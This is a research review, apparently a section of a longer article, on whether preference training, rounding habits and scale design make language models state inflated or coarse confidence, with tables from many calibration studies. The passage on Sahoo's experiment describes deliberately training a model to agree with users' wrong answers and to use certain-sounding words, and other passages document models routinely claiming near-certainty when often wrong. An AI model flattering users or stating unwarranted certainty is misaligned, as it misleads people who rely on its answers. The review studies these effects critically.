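Whenever p is above 0.5, the expected reward keeps rising until q reaches 1. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1 and a model that starts at q = p, the theoretical optimum raises q from 60% to 92%, or from 55% to 77%. Maximal uncertainty, an exact 50%, stays where it is because both answers have the same expected reward. So rewarding right answers should make other token probabilities more extreme even if no rater dislikes uncertainty.

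### Asking the model for a number

A model that always picks the likelier answer can still state only 60% confidence in it. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested whether the confidence five chatbots stated was any better than the probabilities behind their answers. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ, and all 817 from TruthfulQA. Many developers did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from ten sampled answers to each question and compared the estimates with the confidence each model stated with its best guess.

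| Calibration error | TriviaQA: sampled | TriviaQA: stated | SciQ: sampled | SciQ: stated | TruthfulQA: sampled | TruthfulQA: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
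| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

The stated number was better in 12 of the 15 comparisons, though often not by much. This supports the objection to the GPT-4 chart, because models whose answers were too uniform could still give numbers that reflected some of the uncertainty missing from those answers.

Changing the prompt helped more. When Tian and colleagues asked for four guesses with a probability for each, GPT-4's error on SciQ fell from 0.201 to 0.056, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 0.234 to 0.065. Listing rival answers probably leads a model to divide its confidence among them. RLHF had not removed these models' ability to state lower probabilities.

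However, all five chatbots had already been through preference training, and the study did not collect stated confidence from earlier versions of them. It shows that stated confidence can be better than sampled confidence after RLHF, but not whether RLHF raised the stated numbers.

### Before and after PPO and DPO

Leng and colleagues made that comparison with two open models, Llama 3 8B before and after PPO and Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO. Each version answered questions from CommonsenseQA and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The versions with only supervised fine-tuning used a broad range of scores, while both preference-trained versions gave mostly high ones.

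This is the most direct evidence that preference training changes stated confidence, but it is weak evidence about whether models avoid maximal uncertainty. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a model with no idea of the answer should report 20%, or 2 out of 10. A score of 5 means the chosen answer is four times as likely as any other, if the rest of the probability is spread evenly. A model that stops writing 5 on this test has therefore lost a way to express moderate confidence. If it were avoiding maximal uncertainty, it would stop writing 2.

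The change is also harder to see in the calibration figures than in the distribution of scores. Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but when Llama answered directly, its calibration error rose on two of the six test sets and fell on the other four. On CommonsenseQA, it fell from 0.208 to 0.173 while accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%. An overconfident model becomes better calibrated if it gets more answers right and its confidence stays about the same.

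As in the earlier estimates for PPO-M and PPO-C, accuracy plus calibration error gives the highest average confidence a model can have had. For Llama answering directly, the limits were:

| Highest possible average confidence | After supervised fine-tuning | After ordinary PPO | After PPO with confidence requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| SciQ (science) | 97% | 98% | 100% |
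| CommonsenseQA | 93% | 94% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA | 87% | 89% | 99% |
| Object Counting | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Professional Knowledge | 91% | 91% | 100% |

If the model was overconfident throughout, ordinary PPO raised its average confidence by less than two percentage points on every set. The true increase may be larger, because the fine-tuned model's average confidence before PPO may have been below the limit. That would happen if it sometimes gave low scores to answers that were probably right, which is plausible given its broad range of scores.

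Even so, the fine-tuned model was already very overconfident on some tasks before any preference training of its own. On Object Counting, it got 48% of the answers right, and its confidence hardly helped to tell right answers from wrong ones, so a score near 5 out of 10 would have been fair for most of its answers. Its calibration error of 0.505 implies that it was close to certain nearly every time. If its fine-tuning data included responses from earlier chatbots, it may have learned this overconfidence from them, and preference training could still be the indirect cause.

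### When training prompts request a confidence score

The last column of the table comes from a variant that Leng and colleagues ran as a control for PPO-M. In ordinary PPO, none of the added prompts included a request for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias toward high scores had little opportunity to affect the model being trained. In the variant, they added such a request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the uncorrected reward model.

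Stated confidence then went to the top of the scale. On GSM8K, the model's calibration error exactly equalled its share of wrong answers, and its AUC was 0.5, so its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that writes 10 out of 10 on every problem would produce these figures, and the Object Counting results also fit that description. On TruthfulQA, the highest possible average confidence rose from 89% to 99%.

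This result is much stronger evidence linking a biased reward model to inflated numbers than the comparison of finished models. Both runs used the same reward model and started from the same fine-tuned model, and they differed mainly in whether training prompted the model to state its confidence. The effect was weaker in Mistral 7B, where the limits were already above 90% and mostly rose by about a point or less.

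It also suggests that ordinary training may seldom reward high confidence scores directly. Requests for a confidence score are rare in standard preference data. If they are also rare in a developer's training prompts, a reward model can strongly favour "Confidence: 10" and still have little effect on the scores the trained model gives. Any inflation would then have to come from something else, such as a reward for confident wording that carries over to the scores.

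### An attempt to cause miscalibration on purpose

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, deliberately tried to damage Qwen3-8B's calibration by using reinforcement learning to make it sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users even when they are wrong. The training prompts contained a planted wrong answer. The reward was 1 point for agreeing with that answer, −1 for contradicting it, and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that expressed certainty. A control model received supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers.

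Sahoo then tested all three models on 1,000 four-option exam questions from MMLU and took the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence.

| Model | Calibration error | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 | 55.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 | 53.9% |
| Reward for sycophancy and certainty | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 | 54.9% |

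The paper's title implies a much larger effect than the results support. Calibration error rose by 0.006, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), and harmless fine-tuning raised it by a third as much. After a standard correction to the probabilities, the sycophancy-trained model's error was 0.042, lower than the starting model's 0.060.

The null result has several possible explanations. Before training, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that this resistance weakened the effect of the reward. Sahoo describes the starting model as pretrained but attributes the resistance to instruction tuning, so the baseline may already have included some of the training under study. The experiment also rewarded confident wording but measured letter probabilities on questions with no planted answer, so any effect had to carry over to a very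 different task. At most, the result shows that 750 steps of a crude reward for certainty do not necessarily worsen a model's probabilities on other tasks.

### Which training stage sharpens the probabilities?

Some developers publish a checkpoint, or saved copy, after each stage of training, so researchers can separate the effects of the stages. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, used the checkpoints from Tulu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. They asked each checkpoint 22,267 factual questions and counted the answers whose average token probability was at least 95%.

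| Tulu 3 checkpoint | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Entropy of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 3.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 1.94 |

The exact figures are questionable because the study's tables give different accuracies for the same models, but every stage made near-certain answers more common, whether right or wrong, and reduced the entropy of the first token. DPO added the most near-certain errors. Supervised fine-tuning reduced entropy slightly more than DPO did, and the final stage, which used no preference data, continued the trend, so preference training is one of several contributors.

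Huang and colleagues also tested how much of the change came from the chat format, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. They gave instruction-tuned models the same plain prompts as the base models. Without the chat format, near-certain errors in an earlier Llama 3 8B model fell from 637 to 108, compared with 18 for the base model, so about 85% of the increase disappeared. The figure was about two thirds for Qwen3-8B and half for Mistral 7B. They conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence, but these counts don't support that for Llama or Qwen.

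*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) isolates the effect of the training method more cleanly, by applying supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning to the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same data. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. In the DPO pairs, the preferred response was the correct label rather than a response people had chosen, and the rejected one was a random wrong label or, for the mathematics and trivia questions, an empty response.

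The pairwise loss can push stated confidence away from the middle. When raters are divided, the loss is lowest at a modest score difference. When the right answer wins every comparison, the loss −log σ(m) keeps falling as the difference m grows, so a more extreme probability always lowers it further. This pressure would exist even if the raters were perfectly fair. Supervised fine-tuning on the same labels instead uses the log penalty from pretraining, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer is right.

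More extreme probabilities are not necessarily less useful, because a model that is overconfident on average can still be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning gave the best signal for choosing among completed chains of reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning was particularly good for deciding when to stop reasoning early.

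These stage-by-stage results all concern token probabilities, so the objection to the GPT-4 chart also applies to them. They show that models put more probability on their chosen answers after each stage, but such a model could still write "50%" when asked for its confidence.

### Do the stated numbers come from preference training?

Many finished models state very high confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right.

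*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model in scenarios that called for uncertainty. The model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number, mostly by writing 5, the score for "certain". It could evidently recognise and describe an uncertain situation, but failed when it had to convert its uncertainty into a number. This suggests that raters' dislike of hedging is not the main cause. Raters read many hedges and hardly any confidence scores, so their dislike should reduce uncertainty in words at least as much as in numbers.

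The failure could begin in pretraining, when a model learns what confidence scores usually look like. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) looked for the training texts that most affected the confidence scores of several open models. For each score, it compared the influence of texts about the question's subject with that of texts that only discussed confidence. It measured influence by the similarity of gradients, which are the adjustments each text would make to the model. Texts about confidence had more influence in about 56% of comparisons for OLMo 2 13B, while texts about the subject had more influence in about 59% for the 7-billion-parameter version. A model influenced more by texts about confidence may be reproducing how people write about confidence without drawing much on what it learned about the question.

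Xia and colleagues acknowledge that gradient similarity is a noisy guide to what a model would have done had it not been trained on a given text. They also found that post-training moved this balance in opposite directions in different models, which doesn't fit the simple account that preference training always removes the link between confidence and content.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) points to a similar separation inside the model, tracing inflated confidence scores to a small set of components that help write the number but respond little to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting only the ten most important components improved calibration considerably. The experiments don't show which training stage created these components, so the paper suggests comparing pretrained, fine-tuned and RLHF-trained checkpoints next.

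### Frontier models on Humanity's Last Exam

The broadest current comparison of stated confidence comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Models give a confidence estimate with each answer, and Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports their accuracy and calibration error. This error is the square root of the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy across bins. It is never smaller than the ordinary calibration error, so accuracy plus this error is again an upper limit on average confidence. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* names several of the models.

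| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 54.8% | 39 points | 94% |
| Second highest | 46.5% | 20 points | 67% |
| Third highest | 46.4% | 51 points | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 points | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 points | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 points | 89% |
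| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 points | 84% |

When the benchmark appeared, every model that Scale Labs tested had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80 points. The best models now have much smaller errors, but they may not be stating lower confidence. If a model stated 94% confidence in every answer, its error would fall from 88 points to 39 as its accuracy rose from 6% to 55%. The leading model has that same 55% accuracy and 39-point error.

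The second-placed model is an exception, with an average confidence between 27% and 67%. The third-placed model has almost the same accuracy but two and a half times the error. Frontier models with similar ability can therefore differ greatly in how much confidence they state. If the second-placed model was preference-trained, as chatbots usually are, then such training does not always lead to high stated confidence.

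The benchmark probably exaggerates overconfidence, particularly for older models, because its creators accepted a question only if several frontier models of the time failed it. A perfectly calibrated model that states 80% confidence on 1,000 questions would get about 200 of them wrong. If the creators kept only those 200, the model would have 0% accuracy at 80% confidence, an 80-point error that comes entirely from the selection. Newer models weren't used to select the questions, but they may still share some of the older models' mistakes. Wrong answer keys also add to the error. According to the encyclopedia article, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

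The Center for AI Safety, Scale's partner on the benchmark, treats this kind of overconfidence as a hazard in itself. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* includes a test for it among six tests of high-risk behaviour, alongside tests of virology assistance and jailbreak resistance.

A model with 50% accuracy should average about 50% confidence on these questions, but that average wouldn't indicate maximal uncertainty. Only 24% of the questions are multiple choice. On most of the others, a model that doesn't know the answer should state a confidence close to zero, so even a perfectly calibrated model might have little reason to write 50%.

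### A gap at 50% or a general shift upward?

The evidence from question answering fits a general shift upward in stated confidence. In Leng and colleagues' comparison, scores became concentrated at the top of the scale. When training prompts requested confidence scores, Llama wrote scores close to 10 almost everywhere, so moderately high scores became as rare as scores of 5. If the only change were a gap at 50%, models would have kept using 60%, 70% and 80% where those figures were accurate.

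It is less certain how much of this shift comes from preference training. A biased reward model can clearly produce it when training includes requests for confidence. In ordinary PPO, the measurable increase was small, partly because supervised fine-tuning had already left the model highly confident. A tendency to repeat certain numbers may also contribute, since a model that rarely writes anything except 90 or 95 has few ways to express lower confidence.

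Most of these tests used open questions or questions with four or five options, where 50% doesn't express maximal uncertainty. Balanced yes-or-no questions would test this more directly. The Tulu 3 checkpoints from every training stage are public, and Xia and colleagues have already prompted them for probabilities between 0.0 and 1.0. Using the same prompt with balanced yes-or-no questions would show at which stage, if any, the model stops answering 0.5.

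## Do models round the probabilities they state?

A model can leave out 50% because it uses very few numbers. If nearly all its scores are 90, 95 or 100, then 50 is missing along with almost every other number. Rounding alone should make 50% more common than nearby values, since rounding to the nearest 5% turns anything between 47.5% and 52.5% into 50%. Whether a model that rounds leaves out 50% therefore depends on which round numbers it uses.

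Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that early chatbots mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually as a multiple of 5. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 got 93.6% right when it worked through the steps, and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but users could not tell from the scores which answers were wrong.

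### Ninety, ninety-five or a hundred

Newer models still round the confidence they state. In *Rescaling Confidence*, Dai (2026) gave six models 1,000 four-choice questions from MMLU, 1,319 problems from GSM8K and 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. After each answer, the model had to rate its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

| Model | Favourite score | Share of answers with that score | Accuracy of those answers | Share covered by the three commonest scores | Different scores used | Overall accuracy |
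|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% | 21 | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% | 28 | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% | 19 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% | 24 | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% | 17 | 78% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% | 15 | 68% |

The entropy of the scores ranged from 0.95 bits for Gemini to 1.88 bits for Maverick. Using all 101 numbers equally often would give 6.66 bits, and using only four equally often would give 2 bits.

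These results don't show that the models avoid 50%. With overall accuracy between 68% and 81%, a score of 50 may have been right for few of the answers, and the averages don't show how many. Gemini's 79% accuracy at a score of 100 could mean that each of those answers had a 79% chance of being right, or that 58% of them were certain to be right and the other 42% had a 50% chance. Most of the questions also had more than two possible answers, so even a pure guess seldom warranted a score of 50. Dai tested only finished models, so the study has no comparison from before and after preference training.

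Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Gemini gave two thirds of its answers a score of 100, but those answers were right about as often as its answers overall, so that score carried almost no information. Even if its other scores had ranked the remaining answers perfectly, its AUC (where 0.5 is no better than chance) could have been at most about 0.6, but Dai reports 0.79. Dai also puts GPT-5.2's accuracy on GSM8K at 78%, far below what GPT-4 achieved in 2023. For all six models, the gap between the most common score and the accuracy of the answers given that score is exactly four points wider on GSM8K than on MMLU, and exactly four points wider again on TruthfulQA. Real measurements are rarely that regular. Until someone repeats the experiment, the exact percentages and small differences between scales are weak evidence.

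Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) provide independent evidence that models concentrate their confidence scores on a few values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, they had Qwen3-32B label film-review excerpts from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative and state its confidence in each label. The model used only eight scores: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. More than half of its scores were 95. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also concentrated its scores on a few values, with or without a reasoning step.

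SST-2 has two labels, so 50% is the right score for a sentence that could go either way, but Qwen never gave a score below 60%. It may avoid 50%, or it may have been given few ambiguous sentences, since most film reviews are clearly positive or negative. Qwen also never gave a score of 80%, and raters probably don't dislike that number in particular. A model can therefore leave out a number for reasons unrelated to the level of uncertainty it expresses.

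### What lies beneath a rounded score

When a model writes "95", it has chosen a 9 and then a 5, and it gave some probability to other digits at each step. Merdjanovska and colleagues used those probabilities to compute an average score:

score = 10 × Σ d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

where d runs from 0 to 9. Suppose the model gives 70% to a 9 and 30% to an 8 for the tens digit, then 80% to a 5 and 20% to a 0 for the units. The written answer is 95, but the average is 10 × 8.7 + 4 = 91. (The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true.)

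On SST-2, this turned eight distinct scores into 630. But across four classification datasets, the AUC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and calibration error barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. Rounding had concealed some finer information, but the model was about as overconfident without rounding as with it, so rounding and overconfidence are separate problems.

### Coarser and finer scales

If models have learned to write 95 out of habit, a scale without 95 might get better confidence ratings from them. Dai tried five scales that start at 0 and judged them by "metacognitive efficiency", which measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to an ideal observer with the same task performance. A value of 1 means the confidence captures all the available information, and 0 means it captures none.

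| Scale | Score that means 50% | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | None | 0.70 |
| 0 to 10 | 5 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 0.82 |
| 0 to 50 | 25 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 0.76 |

These averages include a seventh model, Llama 3 8B. The scale from 0 to 20 did best for every model, and it also gave the lowest calibration error for the six main models. For example, GPT-5.2's error fell from 0.08 to 0.05. The advantage persisted when Dai made the models' choice of words more random, told GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster, or swapped the meanings of the scale's two ends.

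On MMLU, the entropy of GPT-5.2's scores nearly doubled, from 1.48 to 2.85 bits, when the scale changed from 0–100 to 0–20. A model that already rounds to the nearest 5 loses no precision on the shorter scale, since both give it 21 possible values. A plausible reason for the increase is that the shorter scale removes familiar numbers. People often write "95% sure" but rarely "19 out of 20 sure", so the model may have to rely more on the question and less on a stock phrase.

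Even on the scale from 0 to 20, 61% of GPT-5.2's scores were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, which stand for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The study doesn't report how often any model wrote 10, so it isn't known whether this better scale also brought back honest statements of 50%. The scale from 0 to 5 could not have done so, because it has no whole number in the middle.

Dai kept the top of the scale at 100 and raised the bottom to 20, 40 and then 60, always defining the lowest number as "no confidence". Raising the bottom to 20 made no significant difference, but raising it to 60 lowered efficiency for every model, from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 for Qwen3-30B. On that scale, a model could have expressed 50% by writing 80, an ordinary number. Instead, the scores bunched even more tightly near the top. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's scores covered little more than one point.

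### Does the number 50 attract answers?

Asking for confidence on an irregular scale can distinguish a model's tendency to write the number 50 from its willingness to express even chances. On a scale from 0 to 73, an answer of 50 means 68% confidence, whether or not the model took the unusual range into account. On a scale from 14 to 86, it means exactly 50%.

| Range | Score that means 50% | What a score of 50 means | Multiples of 5, lowest to highest of six models |
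|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50% | 89% to 97% |
| 0 to 97 | None | 52% | 85% to 94% |
| 0 to 73 | None | 68% | 71% to 83% |
| 7 to 79 | 43 | 60% | 70% to 81% |
| 14 to 86 | 50 | 50% | 69% to 80% |
| 3 to 38 | None | Out of range | 58% to 68% |

Multiples of 5 make up only about a fifth of the whole numbers in each range, so models favoured them heavily even where they had no special meaning. Models had the most trouble with the range from 3 to 38, where between 9% and 21% of scores fell clearly outside the limits. This suggests that some models gave familiar numbers with little regard to the instructions.

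Dai also argues that 100 is an especially strong anchor, because efficiency fell for every model when the range was 0 to 97 instead of 0 to 100. But it fell by only 0.02 for each model, and four of the six had favoured 90 or 95 even when 100 was available.

The results for irregular ranges group all multiples of 5 together, so they don't show whether models favor 50 in particular. Counting the 50s separately would help, especially on balanced yes-or-no items like those described earlier. To express even chances, a model that adjusted to the scale would write 50 on the range from 14 to 86 and 43 on the range from 7 to 79, while a model that only associated uncertainty with the phrase "fifty-fifty" would write 50 on both.

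### Where do the favourite numbers come from?

The simplest explanation is that models write the numbers most common in their training text. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) counted percentages in a sample of the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. The counts peaked at multiples of 5 and 10, with particularly high spikes at 50, 95 and 100. This fits the tendency to state round numbers, and it may help to explain why models state 95 more often than 85. It can't explain a shortage of 50s, because models that copied the frequency of numbers in text would state 50 often.

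Perhaps models favor numbers that appear often in talk about confidence. Scientific papers often use the phrase "95% confidence interval", which puts 95 next to "confidence" but doesn't describe how sure the writer is of an answer. The evidence on 100 points against this explanation. *Navigating the Grey Area* examined 100 uses of "100%" in posts that asked or answered questions. Of these, 22 expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty. A model that had learned the meaning of 100% from such posts would be unlikely to attach it to two thirds of its answers.

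Xiong and colleagues suggest that models may be imitating the way people express confidence. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, found strong evidence that people round their answers in the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey that asks for the percent chance of future events. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, followed the same survey from 2002 to 2014 and found that each person's way of rounding was fairly stable. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, while about one in twenty did the opposite. Among numbers ending in 5, respondents favoured 25 and 75.

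So people round most coarsely near 50%, the number that seems to be missing from models' answers. A respondent who rounds to the nearest quarter will write 50 for anything between 37.5% and 62.5%, which adds to the surplus of 50s that surveys already get from people who mean "no idea". A model that imitated these respondents faithfully would write 50 too often. Models have evidently learned people's preference for round numbers but not their habit of answering 50 when unsure, at least when the models rate their own answers.

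A third possibility is that models learn to use round numbers in pretraining, and later training makes one of them the default. The number stated most often differs between models, which supports this. It is 95 for GPT-5.2, 90 for both Llama models and 100 for Gemini. Developers pretrain on much of the same public text, so if number frequencies in that text were the only cause, the models would be expected to differ less. The two Qwen models also differ from each other, although they come from the same developer. The experiments with Llama 3 showed that when training prompts request a confidence score, a reward model that favours high scores can push a model to the top of the scale.

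Training stages other than preference training could also do this. Vicuna, one of the models that Xiong and colleagues tested, was a LLaMA model fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, without RLHF of its own. It was extremely overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.76 on GSM8K. It may well have copied this overconfidence from ChatGPT, in which case preference training was still indirectly involved.

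Dai favours the explanation from number frequencies and supports it with token probabilities. When Maverick and Qwen3-235B were about to write a score, multiples of 5 had over 90% of the probability on their leading candidates. GPT-5.2 still chose multiples of 5 for 88% of its scores when sampling was more random. These results rule out the possibility that the evaluator sees only round numbers because they are slightly more probable than their neighbours. They don't show where the preference came from, because a habit acquired in fine-tuning or preference training would affect the token probabilities in the same way.

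### What does rounding cost?

Misstating a probability raises the expected Brier score by the square of the difference between the stated and true probabilities. If a forecaster rounds to the nearest multiple of w, and the true probabilities are spread evenly between the multiples, the average increase is w²/12. For rounding to the nearest 5%, that is 0.05²/12, or about 0.0002.

| Fault | Added to the Brier score |
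|---|---|
| Rounding to the nearest 5% | 0.0002 on average |
| Rounding to the nearest 10% | 0.0008 on average |
| Rounding to the nearest 25% | 0.0052 on average |
| Stating 60% when 50% is right | 0.01 |
| Stating 90% when 50% is right | 0.16 |

Stating 60% for an even chance therefore carries about 50 times the average penalty of rounding to the nearest 5%, and stating 90% carries nearly 800 times that penalty. Rounding carries a large penalty only when the steps are very wide. For example, a forecaster limited to 0% and 100% would have an average penalty of 0.083.

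By this measure, Gemini's problem is that the score it gives most often, 100, is too high, not that it is round. If each answer it scored 100 had a 79% chance of being right, the excess was 0.21², or 0.044. A score of 80, which is also round, would have reduced that to 0.0001. The excess was larger if the answers varied in difficulty. For example, if half had a 98% chance of being right and half had a 60% chance, the average would still be 79%, but the excess from scoring them all 100 would be 0.080.

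*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) cites 2015 research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues on "superforecasters", the top performers in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters often gave forecasts to the nearest 1%, while typical forecasters tended to use multiples of 10%. Switching from steps of 10% to steps of 1% improves a forecaster's Brier score by at most about 0.0008 on average, and only if their judgement is that precise. Lu cautions that finer forecasts are not automatically better, and the fine steps are probably more a sign of careful thinking than a cause of accuracy. The Brier scores of the 12 models in Lu's study ranged from 0.135 for OpenAI's o3 to 0.274 for GPT-4o mini, a difference far too large for rounding to explain.

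The Brier score understates the harm of rounding to certainty. Rounding 99.6% to 100% adds only 0.000016 to the expected score, but under the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining, a single failure at a stated 100% incurs an infinite penalty. Survey respondents who round coarsely near 50% and finely near 0% and 100% are therefore more sensible than they may look, since the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 often matters more than the difference between 48% and 50%.

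Rounding also makes it harder to use the scores to decide which answers to trust. Merdjanovska and colleagues considered a user of Qwen3-32B who wants at least 98% accuracy on SST-2 and rejects the least confident answers to reach it. Rejecting 23.6% of the answers gave only 97.9% accuracy, and because so many answers shared a score, the next available cut-off meant rejecting 39.7%. With the finer scores computed from the digit probabilities, the user would need to reject only 28.1%.

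## Why do models that forecast events lean toward 50%?

Researchers who build forecasting systems often report that their models are underconfident and tend to give probabilities too close to 50%. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that states 0.6 for an event with a true probability of 0.85. They think this bias probably comes from RLHF. If so, preference training moves forecasts towards maximal uncertainty, which is the opposite of its supposed effect.

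Some forecasting systems lean toward 50%, but nobody has shown that RLHF is the cause. Averaging several forecasts also pulls predictions toward 50%, and other systems are overconfident even though they use similar models.

### Three reports of cautious forecasts

Alur and colleagues at Bridgewater, an investment firm, built a system that runs ten agents, usually copies of OpenAI's o3, which search the news separately and each give a probability. A supervisor agent investigates their disagreements, and a statistical correction then moves the result away from 50%. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, the system had a Brier score of 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for the median forecast of a group of superforecasters.

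Alur and colleagues present two pieces of o3's reasoning as examples of hedging, but both adjustments are much smaller than a drop from 0.85 to 0.6. In one, o3 estimated the chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. The historical rate was about 61%, and o3 lowered its first estimate from 62% to 60%. The index rose, but that doesn't make 60% a bad forecast. In the other, o3 gave César Cielo's 14-year-old swimming record a 97% chance of surviving another month, although it had calculated a chance above 99% that the record would survive a typical week. It explained that swimmers break records mostly at major meets, which was a reasonable concern in the summer of the Paris Olympics.

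In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had similarly hypothesised that the model in their GPT-4-based system hedged because of its safety training. The system rarely gave low probabilities and did worse than the human crowd on questions where the crowd was nearly certain. As support, they reported that when the crowd was within 5 points of 0% or 100%, the system's accuracy was 7% higher but its Brier score was 0.04 worse. If the comparison is with the crowd, the accuracy figure is surprising, because a calibrated crowd that close to certainty would be right at least 95% of the time.

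The system's design could also have made it cautious. Half of its forecasts came from a version of GPT-4 that Halawi and colleagues had fine-tuned on successful forecasts. To prevent overconfidence, they excluded from the training data any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's, and averaged the rest with the crowd's. The system was well calibrated overall. Most of its remaining error was underconfidence, but standard recalibration methods did not improve its scores.

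*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared models' forecasts with prices on Kalshi, a prediction market. A Kalshi contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 80 cents implies a probability of 80%. The models received these prices along with news reports, but most still gave lower probabilities than the market to outcomes that later happened. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave probabilities near 100% even when the market did, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market more closely.

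This comparison included only outcomes that happened, so it can't distinguish hedging from a general lean towards "no". A model that always stated 10 points less than the market would seem less confident than the market on these outcomes and more confident on the ones that didn't happen. The market price may also not be the right probability. Across all 1,367 events in the benchmark, GPT-5's calibration error was 0.042 and the market's was 0.069, and the other four models that Yang and colleagues highlight were also better calibrated than the market. If market prices are too extreme, a forecaster should give probabilities closer to 50% than the market's.

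### How the correction works

Platt scaling, the correction in the AIA Forecaster, works on the log-odds of a forecast, log(p/(1 − p)). The log-odds are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The simplest version multiplies them by a constant a and converts the result back to a probability:

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

If a is greater than 1, forecasts move away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. If a is less than 1, they move towards 50%. A forecast of exactly 50% doesn't change, because its log odds are zero. Alur and colleagues set a to the square root of 3, about 1.73, which Neyman and Roughgarden had proposed in 2022 for combining forecasts. They also found that 2.27 would have worked best on their own questions.

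| Original forecast | After correction with a = √3 | After correction with a = 2.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 67% | 72% |
| 70% | 81% | 87% |
| 85% | 95% | 98% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Even the larger constant, 2.27, is too small to turn 60% into 85%, which would take about 4.3. If 2.27 describes the typical distortion, the model would state about 68% for an event that warranted 85%, so the example of 85% becoming 60% overstates the average error.

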